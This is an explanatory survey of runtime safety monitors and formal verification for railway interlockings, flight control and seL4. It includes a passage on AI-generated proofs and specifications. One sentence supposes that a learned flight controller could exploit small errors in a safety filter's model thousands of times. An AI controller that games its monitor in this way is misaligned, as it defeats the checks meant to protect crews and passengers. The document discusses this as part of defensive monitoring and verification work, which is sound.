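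The developers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priority was critical to its acceptance. In a psychological study, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", in which the system pulls up with no ground ahead, would probably make pilots switch it off. They would then lose its protection in every later emergency.

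To decide which automatic interventions were needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. For each recovery, they calculated the "time available", which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From these flights they derived a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time available than that does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. By the same measure, the braking monitor that acts at 53.4 metres has about 0.37 seconds available if the vehicle holds a steady speed and its position reading is correct.

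Auto GCAS does not meet the definition of a safety kernel because pilots can interrupt it, reduce its safety buffer for low flying or turn it off. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a system it relies on has failed. These exceptions leave some crashes possible, but without them the system would have created new dangers and pilots might have rejected it. The count of saves leaves out needless recoveries and accidents the system did not prevent.

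### Blending commands in flight

Auto GCAS takes over abruptly, which suits a rare emergency. An aircraft that often operates near its limits may need something gentler. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that mixes the commands of the main and baseline controllers:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{baseline}}$$

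The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, where the baseline controller has full control. Guardrails keeps simulating the baseline manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to work out how close the aircraft is to the edge.

In September 2024 the team tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, during five flights with 14 test points. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and permitted airspace. Guardrails kept the aircraft above the altitude floor and out of the forbidden airspace, even when the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards that airspace.

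The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commands correctly, but its model of the aircraft's actuators was too simple. Near the altitude floor, Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the baseline controller. Giving the baseline controller more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit.

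An AI pilot can fly VISTA, but a human flew it in these tests. The tests show that the filter can withstand a determined person. A learned controller might make different mistakes, for example by exploiting small errors in the model thousands of times. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) studies a monitored flight controller that learned by trial and error, but only in simulation.

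Another difficulty, with robots controlled by neural networks, is that a monitor may recognise a failure too late. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed attempts by a robot controller that turns images and instructions into movements. Only 14 of the failures included a moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of recovering by carrying on as before. With a scripted recovery routine, the number rose to 33. The monitors' alarms often came after the last such moment. In about half of the failures, a better alarm would not have helped, because neither carrying on nor the scripted routine offered a reasonable chance of recovery.

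## Specifying and proving the kernel

The interlocking at the junction between the main line and the branch is small enough to prove by hand. Industrial tools go through the same steps thousands of times for larger systems. The hazard is that signals 1 and 2 show green together, so the property to prove is

$$P:\quad \neg(\text{signal}_1 = \text{Green} \;\land\; \text{signal}_2 = \text{Green})$$

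In this model, each route is free, setting or locked. The interlocking has four operations for route 1 and four matching ones for route 2, with the numbers swapped and the points in reverse.

| Operation | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start setting route 1 | Both routes are free and J is clear | Route 1 becomes "setting" |
| Clear signal 1 | Route 1 is "setting", J is clear and the points are in normal | Route 1 becomes locked and signal 1 turns green |
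| Return signal 1 to red | None | Signal 1 turns red |
| Release route 1 | Signal 1 is red, and any train using the route has left J or had time to stop | Route 1 becomes free |

The position of the points and the occupancy of J are inputs. The proof assumes they can change to any value at any moment, so it needs no model of how trains move.

### A first attempt that fails

At the start, both routes are free and both signals are red, so $P$ holds. The next task is to show that each operation preserves it. Only clearing a signal could break $P$, because the other operations never turn a signal green.

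Suppose route 1 is setting while route 2 is locked and signal 2 is green. $P$ holds, because signal 1 is red. But if the detectors now show the points in normal, the interlocking may clear signal 1. Both signals are then green, so the proof fails.

The interlocking is correct. It can never get into that starting state, because it begins setting route 1 only when route 2 is free. The problem is in the induction, which assumes only $P$ about the state before each operation, and $P$ places no condition on the routes. Two routes and two signals have 36 combinations of values. $P$ allows 27 of them, but the interlocking can reach only 7.

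The remedy is to prove something stronger. A natural first addition is that a green signal always has a locked route behind it:

$$Q:\quad \text{signal}_i = \text{Green} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{route}_i = \text{Locked} \qquad (i = 1, 2)$$

This still allows the troublesome state, in which signal 2 is green and route 2 is indeed locked. The proof also needs

$$R:\quad \text{route}_1 = \text{Free} \;\lor\; \text{route}_2 = \text{Free}$$

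Together, $Q$ and $R$ imply $P$. If both signals were green, $Q$ would make both routes locked, which $R$ forbids. Both statements hold at the start, and each operation preserves them:

- Starting to set route 1 requires both routes to be free, so route 2 is still free afterwards. Signal 1 was red, by $Q$, and stays red.
- Clearing signal 1 requires route 1 to be setting, so route 2 must be free, by $R$. Signal 1 turns green just as route 1 becomes locked, which preserves $Q$.
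- Returning signal 1 to red cannot break either statement.
- Releasing route 1 requires signal 1 to be red, so no green signal loses its lock.

The same argument covers route 2, which completes the proof. $Q$ and $R$ allow exactly the 7 combinations that the interlocking can reach.

If a programmer had left out the condition that signal 1 must be red before route 1 is released, the last check would fail, this time because of a real fault. Route 1 could become free with signal 1 still green, and the interlocking could then set route 2 and clear signal 2. A failed check can therefore mean either a faulty program or a weak invariant, and someone has to find out which.

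### The B method

A real train-control program requires tens of thousands of such checks. The B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s, uses software to generate them and to prove most of them. For the part of an interlocking that locks routes, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write an abstract specification in the language of sets and logic. The state might be a set of locked routes, with the invariant that no two routes in the set conflict. One operation adds a route if it conflicts with none already there.
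2. A tool generates the proof obligations, such as "adding a route preserves the invariant". An automatic prover attempts them all, and engineers guide the proofs it cannot finish.
3. Engineers refine the specification, replacing the set with something a computer can store, such as one bit per route. A linking invariant states that a route's bit is 1 exactly when the route is in the set. New obligations require every step of the detailed version to match a step that the abstract version allows. If a loop checked all the conflicting routes except the last, one of these obligations would be impossible to prove.
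4. After enough refinements, no choices remain open, and a translator turns the result into ordinary program code.

Ter Beek and colleagues give figures for two driverless lines in Paris whose automatic train protection engineers developed in this way:

| | Metro Line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | Over 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proved by hand | 8.1% (about 2,250) | 3.3% (about 1,440) |

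The shuttle's program was more than 50% larger than Line 14's, yet it needed about 800 fewer manual proofs. In both projects, certified translation tools produced code in the programming language Ada. The developers did no unit testing (testing each small part of a program separately) on the safety-critical components. They kept the integration tests, which check that the parts work together, and the validation tests of the whole system.

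Siemens later used the method on New York's Canarsie Line, where equipped and unequipped trains share the tracks. Its team concluded that development had cost less overall than with conventional methods, although the proofs had at first seemed an extra burden. Suppliers benefit from such conclusions, and one of the survey's authors works for CLEARSY, the company that makes the main B tool. The survey also reports that industrial use of the method for writing software has declined outside railways, and names the required expertise and the cost of the proofs as key difficulties.

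The proofs establish that the code matches its specification. Showing that the specification keeps trains apart requires a separate proof about the whole system.

### Model checking an interlocking

The B method suits software that a team writes from scratch and reuses. Interlocking programs differ from station to station, and signalling engineers write many of them in Ladder Logic, a graphical language in which each "rung" of a program sets one yes-or-no variable. Railways wanted to check these finished programs without rewriting them.

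A model checker automatically searches a finite model for behaviour that violates a given property. The obvious method is to visit every reachable state, but each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. In the 1990s, researchers could check only interlockings for small parts of a railway network.

One way to shrink the problem is to keep only the part of the program that can affect the property. James, Moller and Roggenbach's *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs* describes a tool that does this. The tool starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable that influences them, repeats this until it finds no more, and then deletes the remaining rungs. At the junction, it would keep the signals, routes and points but drop the lamps on the dispatcher's panel. In two small interlockings, this cut the average program from 331 rungs to 60 and from 238 to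 25. The researchers proved that the shortened program has the property exactly when the full one does. Other researchers divide the railway network into smaller ones and check each separately.

Another way is to prove the property by induction, which avoids visiting the states at all. Engineers can do this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. They use it to look for a counterexample, a state where the property holds followed by one where it fails. If none exists, and the property holds at the start, the proof is complete.

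This runs into the same trouble as the first attempt at the junction, because the solver may return a state that the interlocking can never reach. A technique called k-induction makes such false counterexamples rarer by requiring $k$ good states in a row before the bad one. It has two parts:

- Base case: $P$ holds in the first $k$ states of every run from the start.
- Induction step: if $P$ holds in any $k$ consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

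The method considers only sequences without repeated states, since a run that returns to an earlier state adds nothing. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary induction. At the junction, $k = 2$ is still not enough to prove $P$ on its own. The solver can find a sequence that starts with both routes setting, which never happens in practice, after which signal 2 clears and then signal 1. $P$ holds in the first two states and fails in the third. A larger $k$ excludes more of these sequences, but Vu and colleagues found that it severely slowed verification, so for the Danish interlockings they strengthened the invariant instead.

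James and colleagues developed their tool with Siemens, which has used it to check about ten interlockings against roughly 350 safety principles. The largest program had 12,000 rungs and 75,000 variables, and checking one interlocking took about two hours. The tool found mistakes that Siemens considers impossible to detect by testing. But it could not decide 35–40% of the properties, because induction failed and a limited-length search from the initial state found no violation. In a later student project, an algorithm called IC3, which generates strengthening invariants automatically, decided all of them in less than a second each.

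Some of the counterexamples were real but harmless. An output might flip for a single program cycle, too briefly for any railway equipment to react. Engineers can tell the tool to ignore such brief changes, but James and colleagues advise doing so only after studying the original counterexample.

Several railways now use these methods routinely. In 2009, the Paris transport operator RATP tried a tool from the Swedish company Prover Technology alongside conventional testing on Metro Line 3bis. It then used the tool for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Engineers in Sweden have used another Prover tool on the national network and the Stockholm metro. A French rival, Systerel, verified interlockings for the Swedish Transport Administration between 2018 and 2020.

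### What SafeCap found in British data

SafeCap, the checker that found planted and unnoticed errors in British signalling data, verifies each possible update of the interlocking separately. In *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain why this scales so well. A typical interlocking has about 10,000 possible updates, and the tool checks each against about 50 invariants. This requires about half a million small proofs, compared with around $2^{2000}$ potentially reachable states. Checking an interlocking with 112,560 updates took only 265 seconds.

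One invariant requires that whenever the interlocking commands points to move, every track section over them is clear. These invariants come from signalling standards and don't guarantee that trains never collide. Iliasov and colleagues call proving such a guarantee in the strictest sense almost hopeless, partly because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals.

*Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) describes early trials on five real layouts, in which SafeCap found all 14 known errors. Two were genuine mistakes that other checks had already caught, and the team had planted the other twelve. Because the team also wrote the invariants, finding the planted errors is weaker evidence than finding the problems nobody had expected.

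One of those was an interlocking that set and cancelled routes on request from a neighbouring interlocking, without running any checks of its own. This was safe as long as the neighbouring interlocking ran the checks first. An engineer who later changed that interlocking's program without knowing this could have created a dangerous fault.

SafeCap also found points that could move without an explicit check that the routes over them were free. The program relied on a chain of other conditions to make a dangerous movement impossible. Programmers once wrote interlockings this way to save scarce computing power. Taylor and colleagues suggest making the checks explicit, which would protect against later mistakes and simplify the proofs. The equivalent at the junction would be to clear signal 1 only if signal 2 is red. $P$ would then pass the induction without $Q$ and $R$.

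By 2021 the team had checked 26 British interlockings, 20 of them in live projects. The reported violations included straightforward errors, hidden dependencies like those above, and deliberate exceptions, such as a rule that engineers had relaxed so trains could shunt back and forth in a siding. The rest were false positives. SafeCap took minutes to do work that takes people weeks, but at that stage its results were only advisory, and engineers still did all the manual checks and tests.

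Replacing those checks would require more trust in the tool and its rules. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) formalises SafeCap's reasoning in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) warns that the proofs cover only part of what engineers must verify at each site. It proposes labelling each set of properties with its scope, so that nobody assumes the tool has checked something it hasn't.

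### Checking the configuration data

Most railway suppliers write a general program and adapt it to each site with data such as track layouts, control tables and speed limits. Even a proved program can be unsafe if someone enters the wrong layout. If the data for the junction assigned the points to a neighbouring track section instead of J, the interlocking would check the wrong section before moving the points and could move them under a train.

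SafeCap depends on such data too. Most British track plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files, so a person has to redraw them for the tool, and a mistake in the drawing could cause SafeCap to miss a mistake in the program.

The traditional safeguard is for people to check the data. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes the practice in Belgium. There, the expert who wrote an interlocking's data also tested it, and the project's lead engineer reviewed it, but nobody could test every scenario.

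Engineers can instead write the requirements as logical rules and have a program apply them to all the data. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, give an example involving balises, which are transponders fixed to the track that send data to passing trains. Two balises in the same group and on the same stretch of track must be at least 5 metres apart:

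$$\forall\, b_1, b_2:\; \text{same group and stretch} \,\land\, \text{pos}(b_1) < \text{pos}(b_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{pos}(b_2) - \text{pos}(b_1) \ge 5$$

The checker tests every such pair and reports any that are too close. When a rule changes, engineers edit the formula without changing the checking program.

Siemens adopted ProB, a model checker for B, to check data for several metro lines, including lines 1 and 14 in Paris. In a first test, engineers gave it data containing three deliberate errors. ProB found all three, plus a real defect that manual review had missed.

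Main lines have adopted the practice more recently. In 2019 a French high-speed train ran at 165 km/h through points limited to 100 km/h. According to Lecomte and Germain, accident investigators then called for formal proof, alongside testing, to be an explicit part of judging whether ETCS data has been properly validated.

These tools check the data against rules, and sometimes against other data, but not against the railway itself. If a surveyor records a stretch of track as 50 metres shorter than it is, and every table uses that figure, the data may pass every rule, so someone still has to compare the data with the track.

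### What aviation proves instead

For flight-control software, Airbus has used formal methods mainly to prove narrower facts than "the aircraft does not stall".

Static analysis examines a program without running it. In 2003 a static analyser called Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of an Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors such as division by zero and numbers too large for the space allotted to them. Astrée works with ranges of values. Suppose a formula divides by the airspeed minus 50 knots. If Astrée establishes that the airspeed is between 100 and 350 knots, the divisor is between 50 and 300 and cannot be zero. If it can only narrow the airspeed to between 0 and 350 knots, it raises an alarm, even if other parts of the program rule out exactly 50. Engineers must then investigate the alarm or make the analysis more precise.

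Unit proof replaces the tests of a single function. Engineers write a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true when it finishes, and a prover checks the code against it. For a function that selects the middle of three sensor values, the contract could require that the result is one of the three inputs, that at least two inputs are no larger than the result, and that at least two are no smaller. If the sensor values are 16-bit, the proof covers all of the about 280 trillion possible inputs, of which tests can try only a few. Airbus used this method in place of some unit tests for the A380.

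Neither technique proves that the control law is right or that the sensor readings are true.

The choice of method depends largely on what already exists and how often it changes:

| Method | Where it suits | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| B method | New software that many sites will share | The specification, the refinements and the hardest proofs |
| Model checking with k-induction | Finished programs made mostly of yes-or-no logic | Safety properties, and sometimes stronger invariants |
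| Proving each update, as in SafeCap | Large interlockings written in one specialised language | Invariants that match the signalling standards |
| Data validation | Layouts and tables that differ at every site | Rules, and a comparison with the real track |
| Static analysis | Large existing programs with much arithmetic | Input ranges, and a review of the alarms |
| Unit proof | Small functions with an exact purpose | A contract for each function |

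A project may need several of these methods. A metro line might use the B method for its train protection, model checking for its interlockings and data validation for both. The current European standard for railway software, EN 50716, highly recommends formal methods at every integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Its predecessor gave them the weaker rating of "recommended" at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

### Proofs and specifications written by AI

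AI systems can now do much of the proof work that made these methods expensive. However, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) shows language models failing to prove a representative theorem about seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, July 2026) reports that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 theorems in reglang, a Coq library about formal languages. In another paper's tests, earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. The two papers used different theorems, so they don't measure progress on a single task, and neither tested railway or flight software. But Kan's result makes it hard to argue that the labour of proof will remain the main obstacle.

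Engineers can use an AI system's proofs without trusting the system. Kan's software accepts a proof only if Coq's checker does, and it checks that the agent hasn't dropped any proof obligations. Engineers can delegate the search for invariants just as safely. If an AI system had suggested $Q$ and $R$ for the junction, the same checks would have confirmed them, and a bad suggestion would only have wasted time. James and colleagues are exploring reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, as a way to find such invariants.

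No proof can establish that $P$ is the right property to prove. Suppose an AI system mistakenly specified that signal 1 is never both green and red. Every interlocking satisfies that property, including one that clears both routes at once, so even a flawless proof of it would not show that the interlocking is safe.

Recent papers on AI-written software report this problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning an informal intention into the right specification. It tests AI-written specifications on inputs that programmers had designed to break each other's solutions. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) presents 400 programming problems for which the AI system writes both the specification and the code, and finds that verifying the code against that specification can miss failures.

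Human reviewers miss errors in specifications too. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building whole verified programs, lets AI agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program is wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. Such proofs can only expose specifications that contradict themselves or the reference program, so they would not catch the mistaken version of $P$ at a junction whose interlocking was otherwise sound.

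*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people review a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of generated code. For a safety kernel, they would also have to review the model's assumptions and the configuration data, including the list of conflicting routes.

Lecomte and Germain tried a division of labour like this at CLEARSY. Claude drafted 82 rules for checking ETCS track data, a certified solver applied them, and engineers were to review each one. The team tested 42 of the rules on data with planted errors. Seven reported violations, all matching planted errors; 28 passed; and seven had nothing to check. The solver reports the last group separately because a rule about equipment the layout doesn't contain hasn't verified anything.

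The rules covered only part of what ETCS requires. Lecomte and Germain had catalogued 147 rules from the European specifications. The tool could check only 43 of them from the track layout, and Claude had drafted 22 of those 43. The other 60 drafts were engineering guidelines and consistency checks. The human review was still under way, so the number of wrong drafts was not yet known.

One kind of mistake in the rules confused a position measured from the start of a single stretch of track with a position along the whole line. Suppose one balise is 498 metres along a 500-metre stretch, and the next balise in its group is 1 metre into the following stretch. They are 3 metres apart, but a rule that subtracted one number from the other would give 497 metres and accept the spacing. The solver would be applying the rule correctly, so someone who understands both the notation and the signalling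 requirement has to catch the error. CLEARSY already requires an engineer other than the author to review every rule, and this now includes rules that Claude writes.

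## Keeping the proof valid on real hardware

A proof about source code applies to the running machine only under several assumptions. Suppose the interlocking at the junction runs on an ordinary computer. Even with a flawless proof, five things could go wrong:

- The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a bug and leaves out the check that route 2 is free.
- Another program on the computer overwrites the variable that records route 2 as locked.
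- Another program uses up the processor's time, so signal 1 is still green several seconds after the express has passed it.
- The program rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. The junction's yes-or-no logic avoids this problem, but automatic train protection does not.
- The processor or memory makes a mistake, such as changing a stored 1 to a 0.

### The compiler

Compilers are much larger than most safety kernels. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that GCC, a common C compiler, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The definition of C is also ambiguous in places, so the compiler may give a program a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

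One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. The seL4 project's summary of its proofs cites a study that tested many C compilers for wrong output. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only one for which the researchers found no wrong output, despite using about six years of processor time.

Another remedy is to check the compiler's output each time instead of proving the compiler correct. For seL4, an operating-system kernel, separate tools prove that the machine code behaves the way the correctness proof assumes the C code behaves. A compiler bug that changed the program's behaviour would make this second proof fail.

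Engineers can also compile a program in two different ways, run both versions and compare the results. A compiler bug then goes unnoticed only if both versions make the same mistake.

### Memory that nobody else can write

seL4 is a separation kernel with about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

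Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they use. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, and the operations its holder may perform on it. A timetable program without a capability for the interlocking's memory cannot write there. The kernel also has no general pool of memory, so a program that requests a service must supply the memory for it. This prevents the program from using up the interlocking's memory.

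Researchers have proved that the C code matches its specification. For some processors, they have also proved integrity, which means that programs cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that they cannot read it without permission.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Machine code matches C code | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
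| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Not listed | Confidentiality unfinished in March 2026 |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

The proofs apply only to particular builds for particular boards. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the machine-code proof for only one 32-bit Arm board, although *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced it for RISC-V too. Developers therefore have to check that the proofs cover the exact version they plan to use.

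None of the verified configurations covers the start-up code or the hardware that limits which memory a device may access. A network card can write to memory without going through the processor. If the hardware limiting its access is missing or badly configured, a faulty card could overwrite the interlocking's variables even though no program could.

The project reports no correctness defects in the verified code since the first proof in 2009. Its developers have since found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the code that depends on assumptions about the hardware and compiler. This is the project's own account, but it suggests that engineers should concentrate their testing on the proof's assumptions.

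An application can also run without an operating system. CLEARSY's *Assigning Safe Executed Systems to Meanings* (2022) presents the CLEARSY Safety Platform, a computer certified to SIL 4 that runs the application directly on the hardware. This suits a small kernel, but not a large program that needs Linux.

### Enough processor time

Suppose a control program must run every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processor time. If it had absolute priority, it would block the network driver for 20 milliseconds at a time, and the computer could lose messages. Heiser suggests letting the driver interrupt the control program for at most 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver can then take at most a fifth of the processor's time, so the control program finishes within about 25 milliseconds.

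The version of seL4 that enforces such budgets is not yet verified. Heiser expects its proof in 2027. The existing proofs also cover only one processor core, while most modern processors have several.

Time budgets are useful only if engineers know the longest the kernel's own operations can take. Researchers worked out these worst-case times for an older Arm processor but could not keep the analysis current because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. They have since repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

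The CLEARSY platform shuts down if a program runs late, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will finish on time. The programmer sets deadlines, and the platform checks them against a clock that drifts by at most 105 parts per million, or about 0.4 seconds an hour. The proof can include the assumption that a running program has met its deadlines, because the platform would otherwise have shut down.

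CLEARSY's example is a signal lamp for which flashing is a more restrictive indication than steady light. If the program stalled with the lamp on, a driver would see the less restrictive signal. The safety property is that whenever the lamp is lit at time $t_0$, a dark period of at least one second began within the previous two seconds:

$$\text{lit}(t_0) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t_1 \in [t_0 - 2,\; t_0] :\; \text{dark throughout } [t_1,\; t_1 + 1]$$

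The lamp can therefore never stay lit for more than a second. If the program stalls, the platform turns the lamp off, which counts as a safe failure. An aircraft's flight computer can shut down like this only if another computer can take over.

### Autonomy software on seL4

In 2025 the avionics company Collins Aerospace tested whether seL4 could contain software written without verification in mind. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how engineers ran Collins's autonomy software for groups of drones, unchanged, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included the real computer board, and the drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

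The autonomy software needs several cores to run fast enough, but seL4's multicore support was unfinished, so Collins ran one part on seL4 and two others in the simulator. The ZCU102 board Collins used is also not on seL4's list of verified configurations, so the published proofs may not fully apply to it.

The autonomy software sends commands for airspeed, bank angle and vertical speed to the autopilot. As a separation kernel, seL4 can confine these commands to the permitted channel, but blocking a command for a dangerous bank angle would require a safety kernel on that channel. Collins plans to add a behaviour monitor in a later phase.

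### Rounding errors

NASA's proofs about DAIDALUS, its library for keeping drones away from other aircraft, use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. For example, the common 32-bit format stores 0.1 as roughly 0.1000000015, and near 10 million it can store only whole numbers (Ferreira, 2023, *Improving the Safety of Numerical Programs*).

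Suppose a program must report two aircraft as well clear only if they are at least 1,200 metres apart. The aircraft are on one line, 10,000,000.4 and 10,001,199.6 metres from the origin, so the gap between them is 1,199.2 metres. The 32-bit format rounds the positions to 10,000,000 and 10,001,200, so the program calculates a gap of 1,200 metres and reports the aircraft as well clear. The theorem "if the program reports well clear, the gap is at least 1,200 metres" is true for real numbers but false for this program.

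A safety margin would fix this case. Each position is wrong by at most half a metre, so the gap is wrong by at most 1 metre, and the program could require a calculated gap of 1,201 metres. The 64-bit format would reduce the error to a few billionths of a metre.

Small errors can still have large effects when a program divides. The formula for the time of closest approach divides by the square of the relative speed. If two aircraft fly in the same direction at 200.000001 and 200.000004 metres per second, the 32-bit format stores both speeds as 200. The relative speed becomes zero, and zero divided by zero gives a special value called "not a number". The predicted distance, which is calculated from this time, is then also "not a number", and testing whether it is less than 1,200 metres gives false. A program that alerts only when that test is true would give no alert, even if the aircraft were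 300 metres apart. Checking for zero first would prevent this failure, but a proof has to cover every calculation in the program.

Ferreira set out to do this for the DAIDALUS module that defines "well clear". The PRECiSA tool generates C code from the specification, with bounds on the rounding errors. The code also detects when rounding could make it take the wrong branch of an if-statement. A second tool turns the annotations in the code into proof obligations for PVS, the prover NASA had used for the original theorems.

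PRECiSA timed out on the full module because the module contained too many function calls. Ferreira split the specification into slices, one for each path through the calculation, and used a theorem that the slices together are equivalent to the original. Slicing makes the analysis manageable, but the work covers only one of the library's main modules. It also produces new C code, so the Java and C++ versions that NASA distributes still rely on testing.

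### Processors that make mistakes

A high-energy particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, which engineers call a single-event upset. Suppose route 2 at the junction is locked and signal 2 is green when a particle flips the bit that records the lock. The interlocking now treats route 2 as free, so it can set route 1 and turn signal 1 green while signal 2 is still green. The proof showed that each of the interlocking's operations preserves the invariant, but a bit flip isn't one of those operations.

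*Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, one megabyte would have an error about every 17 hours. Many of these errors do no harm because the program overwrites the affected bit before using it.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains why airliners don't simply use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. Airliners' memory typically corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect values inside the processor. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a flip corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from the others. The inverted copy also makes it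 possible to detect a fault that sets a whole area of memory to zero, because the three copies then no longer match.

Simple programming habits help too. If a loop stops only when its counter equals 10, a bit flip that changes the counter from 9 to 73 will make the loop run past its intended end. A loop that stops when the counter is 10 or more will end at once.

These measures protect stored data better than they protect calculations. Coded computation makes calculation errors detectable on a single processor. In a simple version, the program multiplies every number by a constant, say 97. To add 12 and 30, it adds 1,164 and 2,910 and gets 4,074, which is 97 times 42. If a bit flip changes the result to 4,010, the number is no longer a multiple of 97, and a separate checker can block the output.

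This simple code would miss the error if a processor added the second number to itself, because 5,820 is also a multiple of 97. Engineers can therefore give each variable its own signature, a small number added to its coded value. With signatures of 5 and 11, the correct sum is 4,090, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 97. Adding the second number to itself gives 5,842, which leaves 22, so the checker detects the mistake. Adding another number that changes every cycle lets the checker detect old values. The checker still misses about one in 97 random errors, so a safety system needs a much larger constant.

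Engineers can use two processors and compare their results. The CLEARSY platform has two microcontrollers, each running two copies of the program. It allows a permissive output, such as a lit signal, only if both copies in each microcontroller agree, and it shuts down on any disagreement. The platform also compiles the program in different ways, so the comparison can catch compiler errors.

Two-out-of-three voting uses three processors and accepts any result that at least two of them produce. Suppose each processor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. A system with two processors that must agree would have to shut down on about 2 days in 10,000, while a system with three would lose its majority on about 3 days in 100 million, because two processors would have to fail on the same day.

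The three-processor design stays in service far longer than the two-processor design but is slightly less safe. Any of three possible pairs of processors could agree on the same wrong answer and outvote the third, while the two-processor design has only one pair that could agree wrongly. Both designs depend on the comparator or voter, and neither helps if every processor runs the same faulty program.

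### The A320 and software L104

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

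The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), says the event likely occurred during a switchover between them. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline identified the second computer as the cause and replaced it.

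On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its alert to airlines, Airbus tied the vulnerability to one type of computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. According to AeroMorning, the same computer with earlier software was not affected, nor was an enhanced type called ELAC E.

European and American regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. For most aircraft, this meant going back to the previous software, L103+. The regulators warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60% of those in service. About 1,000 older ones needed a hardware change, which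 took longer.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the change would take three hours of labour per aircraft and cost $255 plus any parts. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

*Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European regulator EASA issued on 8 July 2026, keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install approved versions besides L103+. It still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB published a preliminary report in January 2026 but does not appear to have published a final one by early December.

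Nobody has published direct evidence that a particle flipped a bit on this flight. According to SIDC, Airbus reached that explanation by ruling out every other scenario it tried on a test simulator. SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, because there was no burst of solar protons that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

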